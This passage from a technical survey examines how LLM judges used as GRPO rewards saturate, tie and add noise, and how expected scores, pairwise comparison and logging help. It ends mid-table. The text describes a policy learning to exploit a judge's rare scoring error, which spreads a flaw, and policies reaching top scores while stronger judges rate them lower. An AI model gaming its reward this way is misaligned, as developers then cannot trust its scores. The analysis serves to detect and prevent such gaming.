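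A judge's severity can also change when its provider updates the model. On the same Portuguese essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave scores 125 points higher than its predecessor did. If a developer switches to a new version of the judge during a run, the saturation rate could rise or fall even though the policy has not changed.

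### From five points to ten

To test whether a longer scale relieves crowded ratings, Girrbach and colleagues ran all twelve judges on both a 1–5 and a 1–10 scale. They report how often the answer that GPT-4 preferred scored higher than the rejected one, and how often it scored at least as high. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the share of ties, and subtracting the second from 100% gives the share of pairs in which the rejected answer scored higher.

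| Judge | Ties, 1–5 | Ties, 1–10 | Wrong order, 1–5 | Wrong order, 1–10 | Newly separated pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 43% | 27% | 7% | 12% | 72% |
| Selene 70B | 44% | 34% | 6% | 10% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 52% | 44% | 13% | 17% | 42% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69% | 34% | 14% | 32% | 49% |

The last column divides the increase in correctly ordered pairs by the fall in ties. It is a net figure because individual pairs can change between correctly ordered, tied and wrongly ordered from one run to the other.

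The longer scale reduced ties for all twelve judges but also increased the number of pairs each put in the wrong order. Llama 70B ordered 72% of the newly separated pairs correctly, so it could apparently distinguish some answers that it had tied on the shorter scale. InternLM did no better than chance. Across all twelve judges, 53% of the newly separated pairs were in the right order, so most of the extra resolution was noise.

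This figure probably understates the judges' ability to tell better answers from worse ones, because each rating was a single random draw at a temperature of 0.7 and GPT-4's preferences contain errors, both of which pull the figure towards 50%. But a developer who samples one rating per answer gets the same randomness. For a judge like InternLM, moving from a five-point scale to a ten-point one would mostly replace missing signal with false signal, which GRPO amplifies.

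Scale length matters much less when many ratings are averaged. Son and colleagues regraded their mathematics solutions with a 0–7 scale and with a right-or-wrong question, again averaging 64 ratings. They did this only for the two GPT-OSS judges, whose original scores had not clustered near the top of the scale. The three prompts produced nearly the same rankings, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. Averaging 64 yes-or-no ratings allows 65 possible scores, so even a two-point scale can separate answers finely.

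### GPT-5 on a 100-point scale

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about a long rating scale. It covers best-of-n selection, in which a system generates several answers to a prompt, scores them and shows the user the highest-scoring one. As in GRPO, only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter.

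Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and used four answers to each. Three came from Llama-3.3-70B, one of them under different instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100 at a temperature of zero. The dataset's reference score for each answer served as the measure of true quality.

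GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores. Two answers to the same prompt received the same score 66.5% of the time, whereas their reference scores tied only 16.1% of the time. In 99% of cases, at least two answers shared the highest score, so the system had to choose among them at random.

Landesberg calculated how much of the possible improvement over random choice the judge achieved. For example, if four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.74. A judge that always picks the first answer recovers 100% of the difference between that average and 0.90, while one that ties all four recovers none of it, because the choice is still random. Over the 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 21.0%, with a 95% interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

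The usual check on a judge, correlating its scores with a reference across all answers, would not have revealed this. GPT-5's correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept. But 74% of the variation in its scores, and 81% of the variation in the reference, was between prompts, because some prompts get better answers than others. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GRPO subtracts each group's mean score, which removes the differences between prompts, where GPT-5's scores agreed best with the reference.

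Recovery varied widely between judges, from 19% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69% for GPT-5.2 on 500 shared prompts. Ties for the top score hurt best-of-n selection more than GRPO. If three answers score 90 and one scores 70, best-of-n selection picks among the three at random, but GRPO can still train the model to avoid the fourth.

One would expect a judge that prefers round numbers to use about 20 values, since there are 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100. One of Landesberg's tests is consistent with such a preference. When he rounded the scores to a scale with 20 steps, the tie rate rose only from 65.1% to 65.2% on the prompts used for this test, and recovery stayed at 20.7%. The tie rates on three other datasets did not change.

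Landesberg concludes from this that coarse scoring does not fully explain the judge's poor choices. But the test is weak evidence for that, because rounding can barely change scores that are already round. The test does show that the nominal 100-point scale worked like a 20-point one.

A longer scale also doesn't guarantee fewer ties. GPT-5 tied more often on its 100-point scale than any judge did in Girrbach and colleagues' ten-point test, where tie rates ranged from 23% to 48%. The two tests used different answers, so this doesn't show that a 100-point scale is worse than a ten-point one. Landesberg's answers came from closely related models, and on his three other datasets, only 19% to 37% of pairs tied when the judge rated each answer alone. The similarity of the answers seems to matter at least as much as the number of points on the scale.

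### Rounding or inability

Two answers can tie because the judge prefers one but gives both the same rating, or because it cannot tell them apart. Landesberg tested this by showing GPT-5 both answers at once and asking which was better, with a tie allowed. On 7,000 pairs, the tie rate fell from 59.8% with separate ratings to 3.9%, and recovery, measured here for a choice between two answers, rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately bad, which makes both recovery figures higher than they would be on similar answers alone.

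When GPT-5 rated answers separately, it gave equal scores to both answers in 3,662 pairs where the reference preferred one. When shown both answers together, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Accuracy was 66.3% where the reference scores were close and 94.1% where they were far apart. If GPT-5 identified the better answer in some pairs and chose at random in the others, an overall accuracy of 78.5% would mean that it identified the better answer in 57% of them. Its accuracy over all 7,000 pairs was 81.1%, so the tied pairs were only slightly harder than the rest.

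The translation results agree. On the set of idioms and slang, each pair contained an expert's translation and a weaker machine translation. When DeepSeek-R1 rated each translation alone, it scored the expert's higher in 47% of pairs. The other 53% include ties, which count as errors. Even if all of them were ties, breaking them at random would raise its accuracy only to 74%, and it reached 82% when it saw both translations. For Gemini, the same calculation gives at most 76%, and it reached 89% when it saw both. Seeing both translations must therefore have helped the judges tell which was better, in addition to forcing them to choose.

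Besides producing ties, rating answers one at a time can put them in the wrong order, an error that a finer scale would not correct. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, Gemini separately rated two Chinese translations of a sentence about printers. It gave a 5 to one with an invented detail and a 4 to one that was accurate but stiff. When it rated them together, it gave the first a 2 and the second an 8.

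These experiments show that many ties aren't due to an inability to tell the answers apart, but they don't establish that rounding is the cause. A judge may form a preference only when a second answer exposes the difference. The mistranslated restaurant discount is probably a case of this. In a similar example from Yang and colleagues, Gemini gave a 10 to a translation that left out the word "Circuit" from the name of an American court, then lowered the score to 6 after reading a translation that included the word.

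Repeated ratings or the probabilities behind each rating might recover a preference that the judge rounds away, but they won't help if the preference doesn't exist until the judge sees both answers.

Landesberg's data on repeated ratings suggest that rounding explains only part of the problem. On 500 prompts, averaging five independent ratings of each answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised the accuracy of the judge's final choice only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

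Other ways of breaking ties can mislead. Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores to match the reference more closely. A rescaling that kept the order of the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% but, as expected, left recovery practically unchanged. Letting the adjustment also depend on answer length broke ties and raised recovery by 2.6 percentage points. But among pairs of answers with different scores, the scores agreed with the reference about which answer was better 3.7 percentage points less often.

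Comparing answers directly doesn't always work better than rating them separately. In a stricter test, Landesberg had judges choose the best of four answers, either by rating each one alone or by comparing all six possible pairs. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% of the possible gain with ratings and 12.3% with comparisons, which used 2.4 times as many tokens. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with ratings and 68.6% with comparisons, which used about twice as many tokens. Even when limited to the ratings' token budget, comparisons recovered less than ratings, at 14.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and 73.2% for GPT-5.

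It is unclear how much weight this test deserves. GPT-5's solo ratings recovered 80% here but 21% on the main benchmark, so either the 40 prompts were unusually easy for it or the set-ups differed in some other way. An earlier analysis of 3,741 prompts suggested the opposite of this test. Combining the available comparisons raised recovery for four answers from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of the prompts had all six comparisons, so Landesberg treats the result as exploratory.

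The evidence suggests that strong judges can often tell tied answers apart when they see them side by side, but it doesn't show that combining pairwise verdicts always produces a better ranking of the whole group. Yang and colleagues avoided combining verdicts by having the judge read and rank all the candidates in a single pass, and their gains held for groups of up to four.

### When the policy can adapt

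Landesberg measured how well a fixed judge chooses among existing answers, and explicitly left training out. One difference in training is that the answers are more alike, because every answer in a GRPO group comes from the same policy. He approximated this in a pilot with four samples from Llama-3.3-70B for each of 24 prompts, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference. The judge gave both answers the same score in 69.4% of pairs and recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain. Twenty-four prompts are too few to trust these numbers much, but if they are roughly right, the larger audits overstate how well the judge would choose among answers in training.

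Training also removes the answers that are easy to judge. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt in the main benchmark, GPT-5's overall correlation with the reference rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%. A policy early in training may write many bad answers that any judge can spot. As the policy learns to avoid them, the judge has to distinguish between more similar answers, and its accuracy on the original mixture is weak evidence of how well it will do this.

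A fixed set of answers also can't show which of the judge's mistakes a policy will learn to exploit. Suppose a judge gives most answers a 9 but mistakenly gives a 10 to any answer with a particular flaw, which one answer in a thousand has. The mistake changes the saturation rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, so it would barely show up in an audit. But whenever one such answer appears in a group with seven 9s, GRPO gives it the largest possible advantage. The flaw then becomes more common, and once every answer has it, they all get a 10.

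## What logs from training runs show

Few researchers have published the ratings that a judge gave during training, and their policies were small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters.

### 573 perfect scores out of 600

The saturation rate of 95.5% used in the tie calculations above comes from *Correct Is Not Enough*. Its training system, TraceLift, splits programming between two models. A planner, which is the policy, describes in words how to solve a problem. An executor, whose weights stay fixed, reads the plan and writes the program, which then runs against tests. The planner's reward is

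R = ½ × (test result) + ½ × (quality score × uplift)

The test result is 1 or 0, and the quality score rates the plan's reasoning from 0 to 1. The uplift is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without one, estimated from three attempts under each condition. The quality score is multiplied by the uplift, so a well-written plan earns nothing extra unless it helps the executor.

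In the main version, the quality score comes from a reward model trained to tell good reasoning from deliberately damaged reasoning about the same problem. For comparison, the researchers replaced it with a general chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which rated each plan from 0 to 10 using the same rubric. The rubric allowed one decimal place, so the judge had 101 possible scores, but 573 of the 600 ratings logged during training were perfect 10s. The mean was 9.90, which implies that the other 27 ratings averaged about 7.8.

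So many plans are unlikely to have been flawless, since the planner and executor together solved only about half of the test problems after training, though some of those failures probably came from the executor and the training problems were different. The judge may well have missed the kinds of mistakes the planner made, because it was about the same size as the planner and from the same model family. The paper gives only one total for the run, so the scores may have been saturated from the first step or become so later.

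### What a constant score does to the reward

Identical quality scores don't tie the rewards in this system, because the test results and uplifts can still differ. Let q be the probability that the executor succeeds with a given plan, q₀ the probability that it succeeds without one, and c the quality score that the judge gives to every plan. The expected reward is then

½q + ½c(q − q₀) = ½(1 + c)q − ½c·q₀

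Every plan for a given problem has the same last term, and ½(1 + c) is positive. The plans therefore rank in order of q, as they would if the tests were the only reward.

GRPO's normalization makes it unsafe to extend this conclusion, as the paper does, to judges whose scores are nearly constant. If eight plans all pass the tests with an uplift of one third, and the judge gives seven of them 1.0 and one 0.8, the rewards are 0.667 and 0.633. The plan with the lower reward then gets an advantage of −2.65, the largest penalty possible in a group of eight. A rare low score therefore determines the whole update when all the plans work equally well, though it has little effect when the test results differ.

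The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after training Qwen2.5-7B with different rewards. HumanEval+ repeats the HumanEval problems with stricter tests.

| Reward | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.9 | 60.4 | 58.0 | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Tests only | 70.1 | 61.6 | 59.0 | 32.8 | 52.3 |
| Tests, prompted judge × uplift | 67.1 | 62.2 | 58.8 | 31.8 | 51.5 |
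| Tests, trained reward model × uplift | 72.6 | 64.0 | 61.2 | 36.0 | 54.9 |
| Tests, trained reward model without uplift | 65.9 | 60.4 | 58.4 | 33.5 | 51.5 |

According to the algebra, if the judge almost always gives full marks, training should resemble training on the tests alone. The result for the prompted judge fits this prediction, as its run and the tests-only run differ by only 0.7 percentage points, or about nine of 1,228 test problems.

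The trained reward model's 3.3-point lead over the judge is weaker evidence about saturation, because training may have made the model better at finding errors as well as more likely to use the whole scale. In a held-out check on school mathematics, it scored the good reasoning above the damaged version in 99% of pairs. Yet adding its score to the reward without multiplying by the uplift made the planner no better than it was with the saturated judge, since separating plans clearly is of little use if the score favours plans that read well but don't help.

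Estimating the uplift from five attempts instead of three lowered the overall score by 1.7 points, even though more attempts should make the estimate more accurate. Differences of a point or two in this table may therefore be due to chance.

### How much of the remaining spread is noise

Ratings can lose most of their information without reaching the top of the scale. For example, Zhang, Chen and colleagues described scores that fell within a narrow band, which they called discriminative collapse. They checked how much of the spread within that band reflected differences between the answers.

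During training, the agent wrote a group of answers to one prompt. The judge rated each answer once, and the standard deviation of those scores is σ_group. The judge then rated every answer several more times, and the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same answer is σ_noise. The two standard deviations were about equal.

This might suggest that the scores were half signal and half noise, but σ_group already contains noise, because each answer's single score includes whatever random error the judge made that time. If the errors are unrelated to the quality of the answers, the variances add up:

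σ_group² = σ_true² + σ_noise²

Here σ_true is the spread that would remain if the judge made no random errors. Repeatable differences therefore account for a fraction 1 − (σ_noise/σ_group)² of the observed variance.

| σ_group ÷ σ_noise | Share of variance from repeatable differences |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% |
| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.5 | 56% |
| 2.0 | 75% |
| 3.0 | 89% |

Taken literally, equal values mean that the judge's scores contained no information about which answer was better. GRPO would still have turned those scores into advantages of the usual size, because it divides by σ_group.

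But a single group can't support such an exact conclusion. Even with 16 answers, the largest group size in these experiments, random variation changes an estimated standard deviation by about 18%. The true ratio could easily be 1.2, and then almost a third of the variance would be real. The measurement also covers only one prompt at one point in training, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is or how it develops. Using a stronger judge doesn't necessarily prevent the problem, since these experiments used Qwen3-Max as the judge to train the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

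Repeated rating also misses systematic errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list a preference for longer answers among the sources of noise, but a judge with that preference will favour the same long answer every time. The preference adds to σ_group and leaves σ_noise unchanged, so the formula counts it as a real difference. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a somewhat broader test, which compares scores for the same response under variations that preserve the meaning and so shouldn't affect the score. This can reveal a judge's sensitivity to wording, but not a bias that is present in every variation.

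### When the judge has little room left

Progress is also hard to measure when a judge's scores are near their maximum. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and programming with several kinds of reward, then graded each trained model's answers with several scorers. Two of the scorers, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B, were language models that gave yes-or-no verdicts. The main measure, Pass@32, is the share of problems for which a scorer accepts at least one of 32 answers.

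In mathematics, the scorers accepted an answer to between 61% and 65% of the problems before training, leaving room to improve by 35 to 39 percentage points. Every trained model gained between 28 and 33 points, and the five scorers' estimates of any one model's gain differed by at most 1.1 points.

In programming, the judges' scores could rise by only 4.0 and 4.5 percentage points when training began, equivalent to about 17 and 19 of the 421 problems.

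| Model | Accepted by the 72B judge | Accepted by the 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 404 | 402 |
| Trained on the 72B judge's verdicts, first run | 407 (+3) | 404 (+2) |
| Trained on the 72B judge's verdicts, second run | 407 (+3) | 408 (+6) |
| Trained on the 7B judge's verdicts | 405 (+1) | 405 (+3) |

The two runs that used the 72B judge's verdicts differed only in their random seed. They were equally good according to the larger judge, but according to the smaller one, the second run gained three times as much as the first. Every change in the table is positive, so a developer who looked at only one run and one judge would probably report an improvement, possibly based on one extra problem.

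Fetanat treats the effect on programming as unresolved. Fetanat didn't save the judges' verdicts on individual problems, so readers can't calculate an uncertainty interval from paired results. The study also lacks an independent check, because the program that ran the code tests had faults that let wrong answers pass, such as never calling the function containing HumanEval's tests. Fetanat withheld the affected results and excluded three runs that had used the faulty tests as their reward.

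Pass@32 causes part of the ceiling because it gives a judge 32 chances to accept an answer. On average, the two judges accepted 84% and 81% of single answers before training, and the three trained models raised these rates by between 0.8 and 1.5 points. The two seeds had similar gains under both judges by this measure. The single-answer rate is closer to the rewards GRPO uses. If every problem had an 84% chance of acceptance, a quarter of groups of eight answers would tie at the top score, and differences between problems would raise that share.

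The 72B judge also overestimated how many HumanEval problems two untrained models could solve. Its Pass@32 for them was 7 to 9 points higher than the result from a repaired version of the tests, so some problems that seemed to leave no room for improvement still had no working solution. The gap on MBPP was far larger, but mostly because the prompts left out the function name that the tests required, which made correct programs fail.

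### Verdicts and ratings in the same training setup

None of these studies compared otherwise identical runs with different rating scales, so they can't show what a longer or shorter scale would have changed. Zhang, Li and colleagues came closer by training two policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions that each had a list of criteria. The judge marked each criterion true or false in some runs and rated it from 0 to 10 in others, with everything else fixed.

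Ratings lowered the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the share of fully tied groups in seven. When GPT-OSS-20B supplied the reward, policies trained on ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, according to a stronger grader. The average gain was about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the weaker Qwen2.5-3B as judge, they did better in only three of eight, and the average gain was 0.004.

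GPT-OSS-20B's ratings agreed slightly less often than its true-or-false verdicts with a majority vote of three stronger models, but they produced fewer ties and led to better training. The ratings were also more repeatable, which may explain why the extra distinctions helped. The gains were roughly as large as the variation between repeated runs, and several exceeded it. The experiment compares a ten-point scale with a yes-or-no verdict, so it doesn't establish whether a judge that gives mostly 10s would benefit from a longer scale.

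By contrast, asking the judge to assess all the criteria in one call raised the share of fully tied groups in all eight combinations and usually lowered the trained policy's score. With the smaller judge, it also produced more "true" verdicts. A developer who batches criteria to save money may therefore pay for more groups that provide no training signal.

### What to record during training

The saturation rate is the easiest quantity to log. A developer should record it for the judge's score before combining that score with anything else, because in TraceLift the total rewards could vary normally while the judge gave almost everything the maximum score.

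The share of tied groups measures how much of the batch produces no update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, recommends logging it from the first step, because learning can stop while the other charts still look normal. He et al. track a closely related quantity, the Advantage Collapse Rate.

TRL, a widely used open-source training library, records this share as `frac_reward_zero_std`. Hugging Face's documentation page *GRPO Trainer* defines it as the fraction of samples whose reward has a standard deviation of zero, meaning that all the answers to that prompt scored the same. By default, TRL doesn't penalize the model for moving away from the starting model, so the answers to these prompts contribute nothing to the gradient.

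TRL computes `reward_std` over the whole batch, so it mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. If half the prompts get only 10s and the other half only 6s, `reward_std` is about 2 even though the answers within each group all have the same score. The swift training library computes `reward_std` within each group and then averages the results, which is the figure that matters for GRPO. A developer who switches from TRL to swift could therefore see `reward_std` fall sharply even if the policy hasn't changed.

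verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for training image and video generators, recommends watching both the average spread within groups and the share of groups with no spread. It treats a persistent share above one half as a sign that rewards have saturated or that the tasks are badly matched to the model's ability. A falling average spread usually gives an earlier warning. The threshold of one half is a rule of thumb, and a run can keep learning from the remaining groups if their differences are real.

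When the reward is a weighted sum, rounding errors can make rewards that should be equal differ slightly. *EvoRS* (2026) therefore counts a group as tied if its highest and lowest rewards differ by no more than one millionth. It also warns that large variance from noisy penalties is not evidence of a good reward.

To find out whether the spread is noise, a developer can repeat the measurement by Zhang, Chen and colleagues on many groups. Rating every answer in 50 groups of eight another four times takes 1,600 calls to the judge, fewer than two training batches of the size that Liu and colleagues used. The repeated ratings must use the same temperature and instructions as the training run. Averaging the variances over all 50 groups before subtracting the noise from the observed spread gives a much steadier estimate than a single group does. By repeating the check every few hundred steps, the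 developer could see whether the real differences are shrinking or the judge is getting noisier. The check can't show whether the differences reflect quality, and some policies have reached the top score while a stronger judge's ratings of their answers fell.

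## Experiments that draw a finer score from the same judge

Before a language model writes a rating, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The written rating is either the most likely token or one sampled from the distribution, and it leaves out the other probabilities. Two answers that both get a 10 may therefore have quite different rating probabilities. Several methods use these probabilities to separate tied answers, which rescaling the written ratings cannot do.

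### The expected score

Suppose a judge gives one answer a 40% chance of a 9 and a 60% chance of a 10. For another answer, the chances are 10% and 90%. The most likely rating is 10 both times, but the expected scores differ:

0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.6

0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9

The general formula rescales the probabilities of the permitted ratings so that they sum to 1, multiplies each rating by its rescaled probability, and adds up the results. It needs only one call to the judge, but it requires token probabilities, which not every provider offers. In this example, the expected score always puts the second answer ahead, whereas sampling one rating per answer would give a tie 58% of the time, put the second answer ahead 36%, and put the first ahead 6%.

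Wang, Zhang and Choi tested whether this order tends to be right in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). They note that Lee and colleagues' paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had already pointed out the benefits of the expected score but had not compared it with the most likely rating. Four judges rated answers from 1 to 9 on two benchmarks, RewardBench and MT-Bench, which supply pairs of answers with a known preference. The expected score was more accurate than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. In some of these, the judge saw both answers at once. When the judge rated each answer alone and gave no reasoning first, the expected score was more accurate in 19 of 20.

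Nearly all of that advantage came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the expected score ordered 72% of those correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, 35% of pairs tied, and the expected score ordered 69% of those correctly. Since the benchmark counts a tie as half right, breaking ties accounts for gains of about 3.7 and 6.7 percentage points, out of measured gains of 4.0 and 7.1.

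Lengthening the scale from 9 points to 99 brought no further gain. The accuracy of GPT-4o's expected score fell by 1.3 points, and Llama's stayed the same. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more than on the shorter scale, perhaps because of the same tendency to give round numbers that left GPT-5 with about 20 usable values on a 100-point scale. Wang, Zhang and Choi also penalized uncertainty by subtracting a measure of how far the rating might fall below its expected value. In the example, this would lower the 9.6 to 9.22 and the 9.9 to 9.62. The penalty raised accuracy by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama.

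Girrbach and colleagues compared the expected score with two other ways of using a judge's internal state. In one, they ask the judge whether the answer is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. The table gives each judge's average accuracy on ten sets of answer pairs, with ties broken at random. It also gives the rank correlation with GPT-5-Mini's ordering of 22 models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

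| Judge | Accuracy: rating 1–10 | Accuracy: expected score | Accuracy: "yes" | Rank corr.: rating 1–10 | Rank corr.: expected score | Rank corr.: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.41 |

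The expected score performed best for three of the four judges and failed badly for the fourth. The probability of "yes" performed less well, and it also has a saturation problem because its values tended to be close to 0 or 1.

The other method trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations at the point where the rating would appear. For Qwen3 14B, probes reached 78% accuracy and a rank correlation of up to 0.46, so the activations did contain usable information about quality. However, probes need labelled pairs of better and worse answers, and the best results came from probes trained on prompts from the same dataset as the ranking test.

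### Fewer conflicts and a small training gain

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) combined the expected score with a 100-point scale and converted the result back to five points. They measured how often the scores a judge gives two answers separately conflict with its verdict when it compares them directly. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of conflicting pairs fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. For three other judges, it fell by 5 to 8 percentage points.

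These figures reflect ties more than accuracy. The paper counts two equal scores as conflicting with any verdict that names a winner, so breaking such ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts. When the paper compared both kinds of score with reference scores that people had checked, the new score was at best slightly more accurate than the ordinary rating. It was closer to the reference in 45% to 57% of cases on the five-point scale, depending on the judge, and in 52% to 56% on the 100-point scale.

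*TrustJudge* also tested the scores as a source of preference pairs for DPO. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with a standard set of answers to 805 questions.

| Model and source of preferences | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five-point ratings | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, expected score on 100 points | 24.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five-point ratings | 15.1% | 16.8% |
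| Qwen2.5-7B, expected score on 100 points | 18.8% | 18.5% |

The finer score raised the win rate by 3.2 and 3.7 points over five-point ratings, or by 1.4 and 1.7 after adjusting for length. With 805 questions, the sampling error of a win rate near 20% is about 1.4 points, so the adjusted gains could be due to chance. The paper's text reports much larger gains, of 16.2 and 10.7 points, but those are relative to the models before preference training. The training answers also came from several different models, which makes them easier to tell apart than eight answers from one policy.

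### Reasoning before the rating

Developers often ask a judge to write an explanation before it gives a score, hoping for a more careful rating. The explanation removes much of the spread in probability across ratings that the expected score relies on. For example, once the judge has written that an answer is accurate but slightly too long, it puts almost all the probability on one number.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning narrowed the judges' rating distributions. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale to 0.3 for GPT-4o, and from 0.8 to 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. The next table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs that each judge ordered correctly when it rated answers one at a time.

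| Judge | Most likely rating, with reasoning | Most likely rating, without | Expected score, with reasoning | Expected score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Leaving out the reasoning raised the accuracy of the expected score by 6.5 points on average, but raised the accuracy of the most likely rating by only 1.4. For the three small judges, the option that used the least compute also performed best.

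These judges wrote only a brief explanation from a single prompt design, and none had the long reasoning training that newer models get, so the results don't show that judges shouldn't reason. GPT-4o lost very little either way. Whether or not the judge reasons, its expected score also doesn't measure how well it resists a policy trained to raise its scores.

### Ratings that take more than one token

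Asking the judge for a finer score in decimals, such as 3.8, makes its probabilities hard to interpret, as Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*. A model writes 3.8 as three tokens: "3", the decimal point and "8". The probability of the first token covers everything from 3.0 to 3.9, so it doesn't measure confidence in any particular score. Different tokenizers (the components that cut text into tokens) might also divide a score such as 3.85 differently.

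Suppose a judge is equally likely to write 3.9 or 4.1. Both scores are close to 4, but the first token is equally likely to be 3 or 4, so an expected score computed from that token alone would be 3.5.

Whole numbers can cause the same trouble, which may be why the expected score failed for Qwen3 14B. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a 10 starts with the same token as a 1. If the calculation used only the first token, it would have counted a 10 as a 1, which would explain the negative rank correlation. The tokenizers of Llama 3 and Phi-4 treat 10 as a single token, and the expected score worked for both. Girrbach and colleagues instead attribute Qwen's failure to poorly calibrated probabilities. A scale from 0 to 9, like the one Liu and colleagues used, or from 1 to 9, avoids the tokenization problem.

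Ji and colleagues' own method, Expected Value Alignment, keeps the written score to a whole number from 1 to 5 and trains the judge so that its expected score is accurate. Their judge is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rates proposed steps in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. Experts had given each training example scores with decimals. The training loss is

L = L_text + 0.5 × (expected score − expert's score)²

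where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the written critique and the rounded score, and the second term is averaged over three scores, for logic, clarity and fit with the current state of the proof. If an expert gave a 3.8, the judge learns to write a 4 while leaving some probability on 3.

On 400 held-out examples, this judge scored the correct proposal above the flawed one in 84.6% of pairs. The same base model with ordinary training, scored by the whole numbers it wrote, did so in 78.5%. A model with a separate numerical output instead of written scores reached 81.2%, though its errors in predicting the experts' scores were slightly smaller than those of Ji and colleagues' judge. Their judge differed from the ordinarily trained one in two ways, an extra training loss and a finer way of reading the score. Computing the expected score of the ordinarily trained judge would have shown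 how much the loss contributed. Ji and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

### Averaging repeated ratings

Where token probabilities aren't available, a developer can approximate the expected score by averaging several sampled ratings. With five ratings for each of the two answers in the earlier example, the chance of a tie falls from 58% to 16% and the chance of the right order rises from 36% to 79%, while the chance of the wrong order stays at about 6%. This requires five calls per answer, compared with one when token probabilities are available.

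But if the judge reasons first, the two methods no longer measure the same thing. Suppose a judge notices a factual error in half of its attempts, and gives a 6 when it does and a 10 when it doesn't. Once it has reasoned, almost all the probability is on one rating, so the expected score from one call is close to 6 or close to 10. It takes repeated calls to find the judge's average of 8. Ji and colleagues saw a milder version of this in preliminary tests. At a temperature of 0.7, the critique sometimes changed between runs, which changed the score probabilities that followed. They switched to a temperature of zero, which makes the score repeatable by always using the same critique. They also suggest averaging the expected score over several critiques, but did not test it.

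Averaging repeated ratings can remove ties without making the judge much better at choosing between answers. In Landesberg's experiment, averaging five ratings per answer eliminated most ties for first place but raised the accuracy of GPT-5's final choice by only three percentage points. Averaging can't correct for a mistake in an answer that the judge misses every time. However, the spread of repeated ratings shows whether a gap of 0.3 between two averages is larger than chance would produce, which a single expected score can't show.

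### Probabilities for separate criteria

Another way to get more values is to replace the overall rating with a list of yes-or-no criteria and add up the results. Ten equally weighted criteria allow only eleven totals, however, and good answers may satisfy all of them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERPO*, use the judge's probability of a positive verdict on each criterion instead:

q = p(true) / (p(true) + p(false))

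Suppose two answers both pass three criteria. The judge's probabilities are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 for the first answer and 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 for the second. Counting verdicts gives both answers full marks, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.85 and 0.95.

SERPO trains a model on a benchmark's questions without reference answers or outside help. One frozen copy of the original model judges the answers, and another frozen copy writes the criteria and revises them as the policy improves. The reward is a weighted average of the judge's probabilities for each criterion, and GRPO compares eight answers per question. One experiment replaced the probabilities with plain verdicts. GPT-5.1 graded the trained models' answers on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and LLMEval-Med, another medical test. The third test, MedQA, is multiple-choice and needs no grader.

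| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench | MedQA | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
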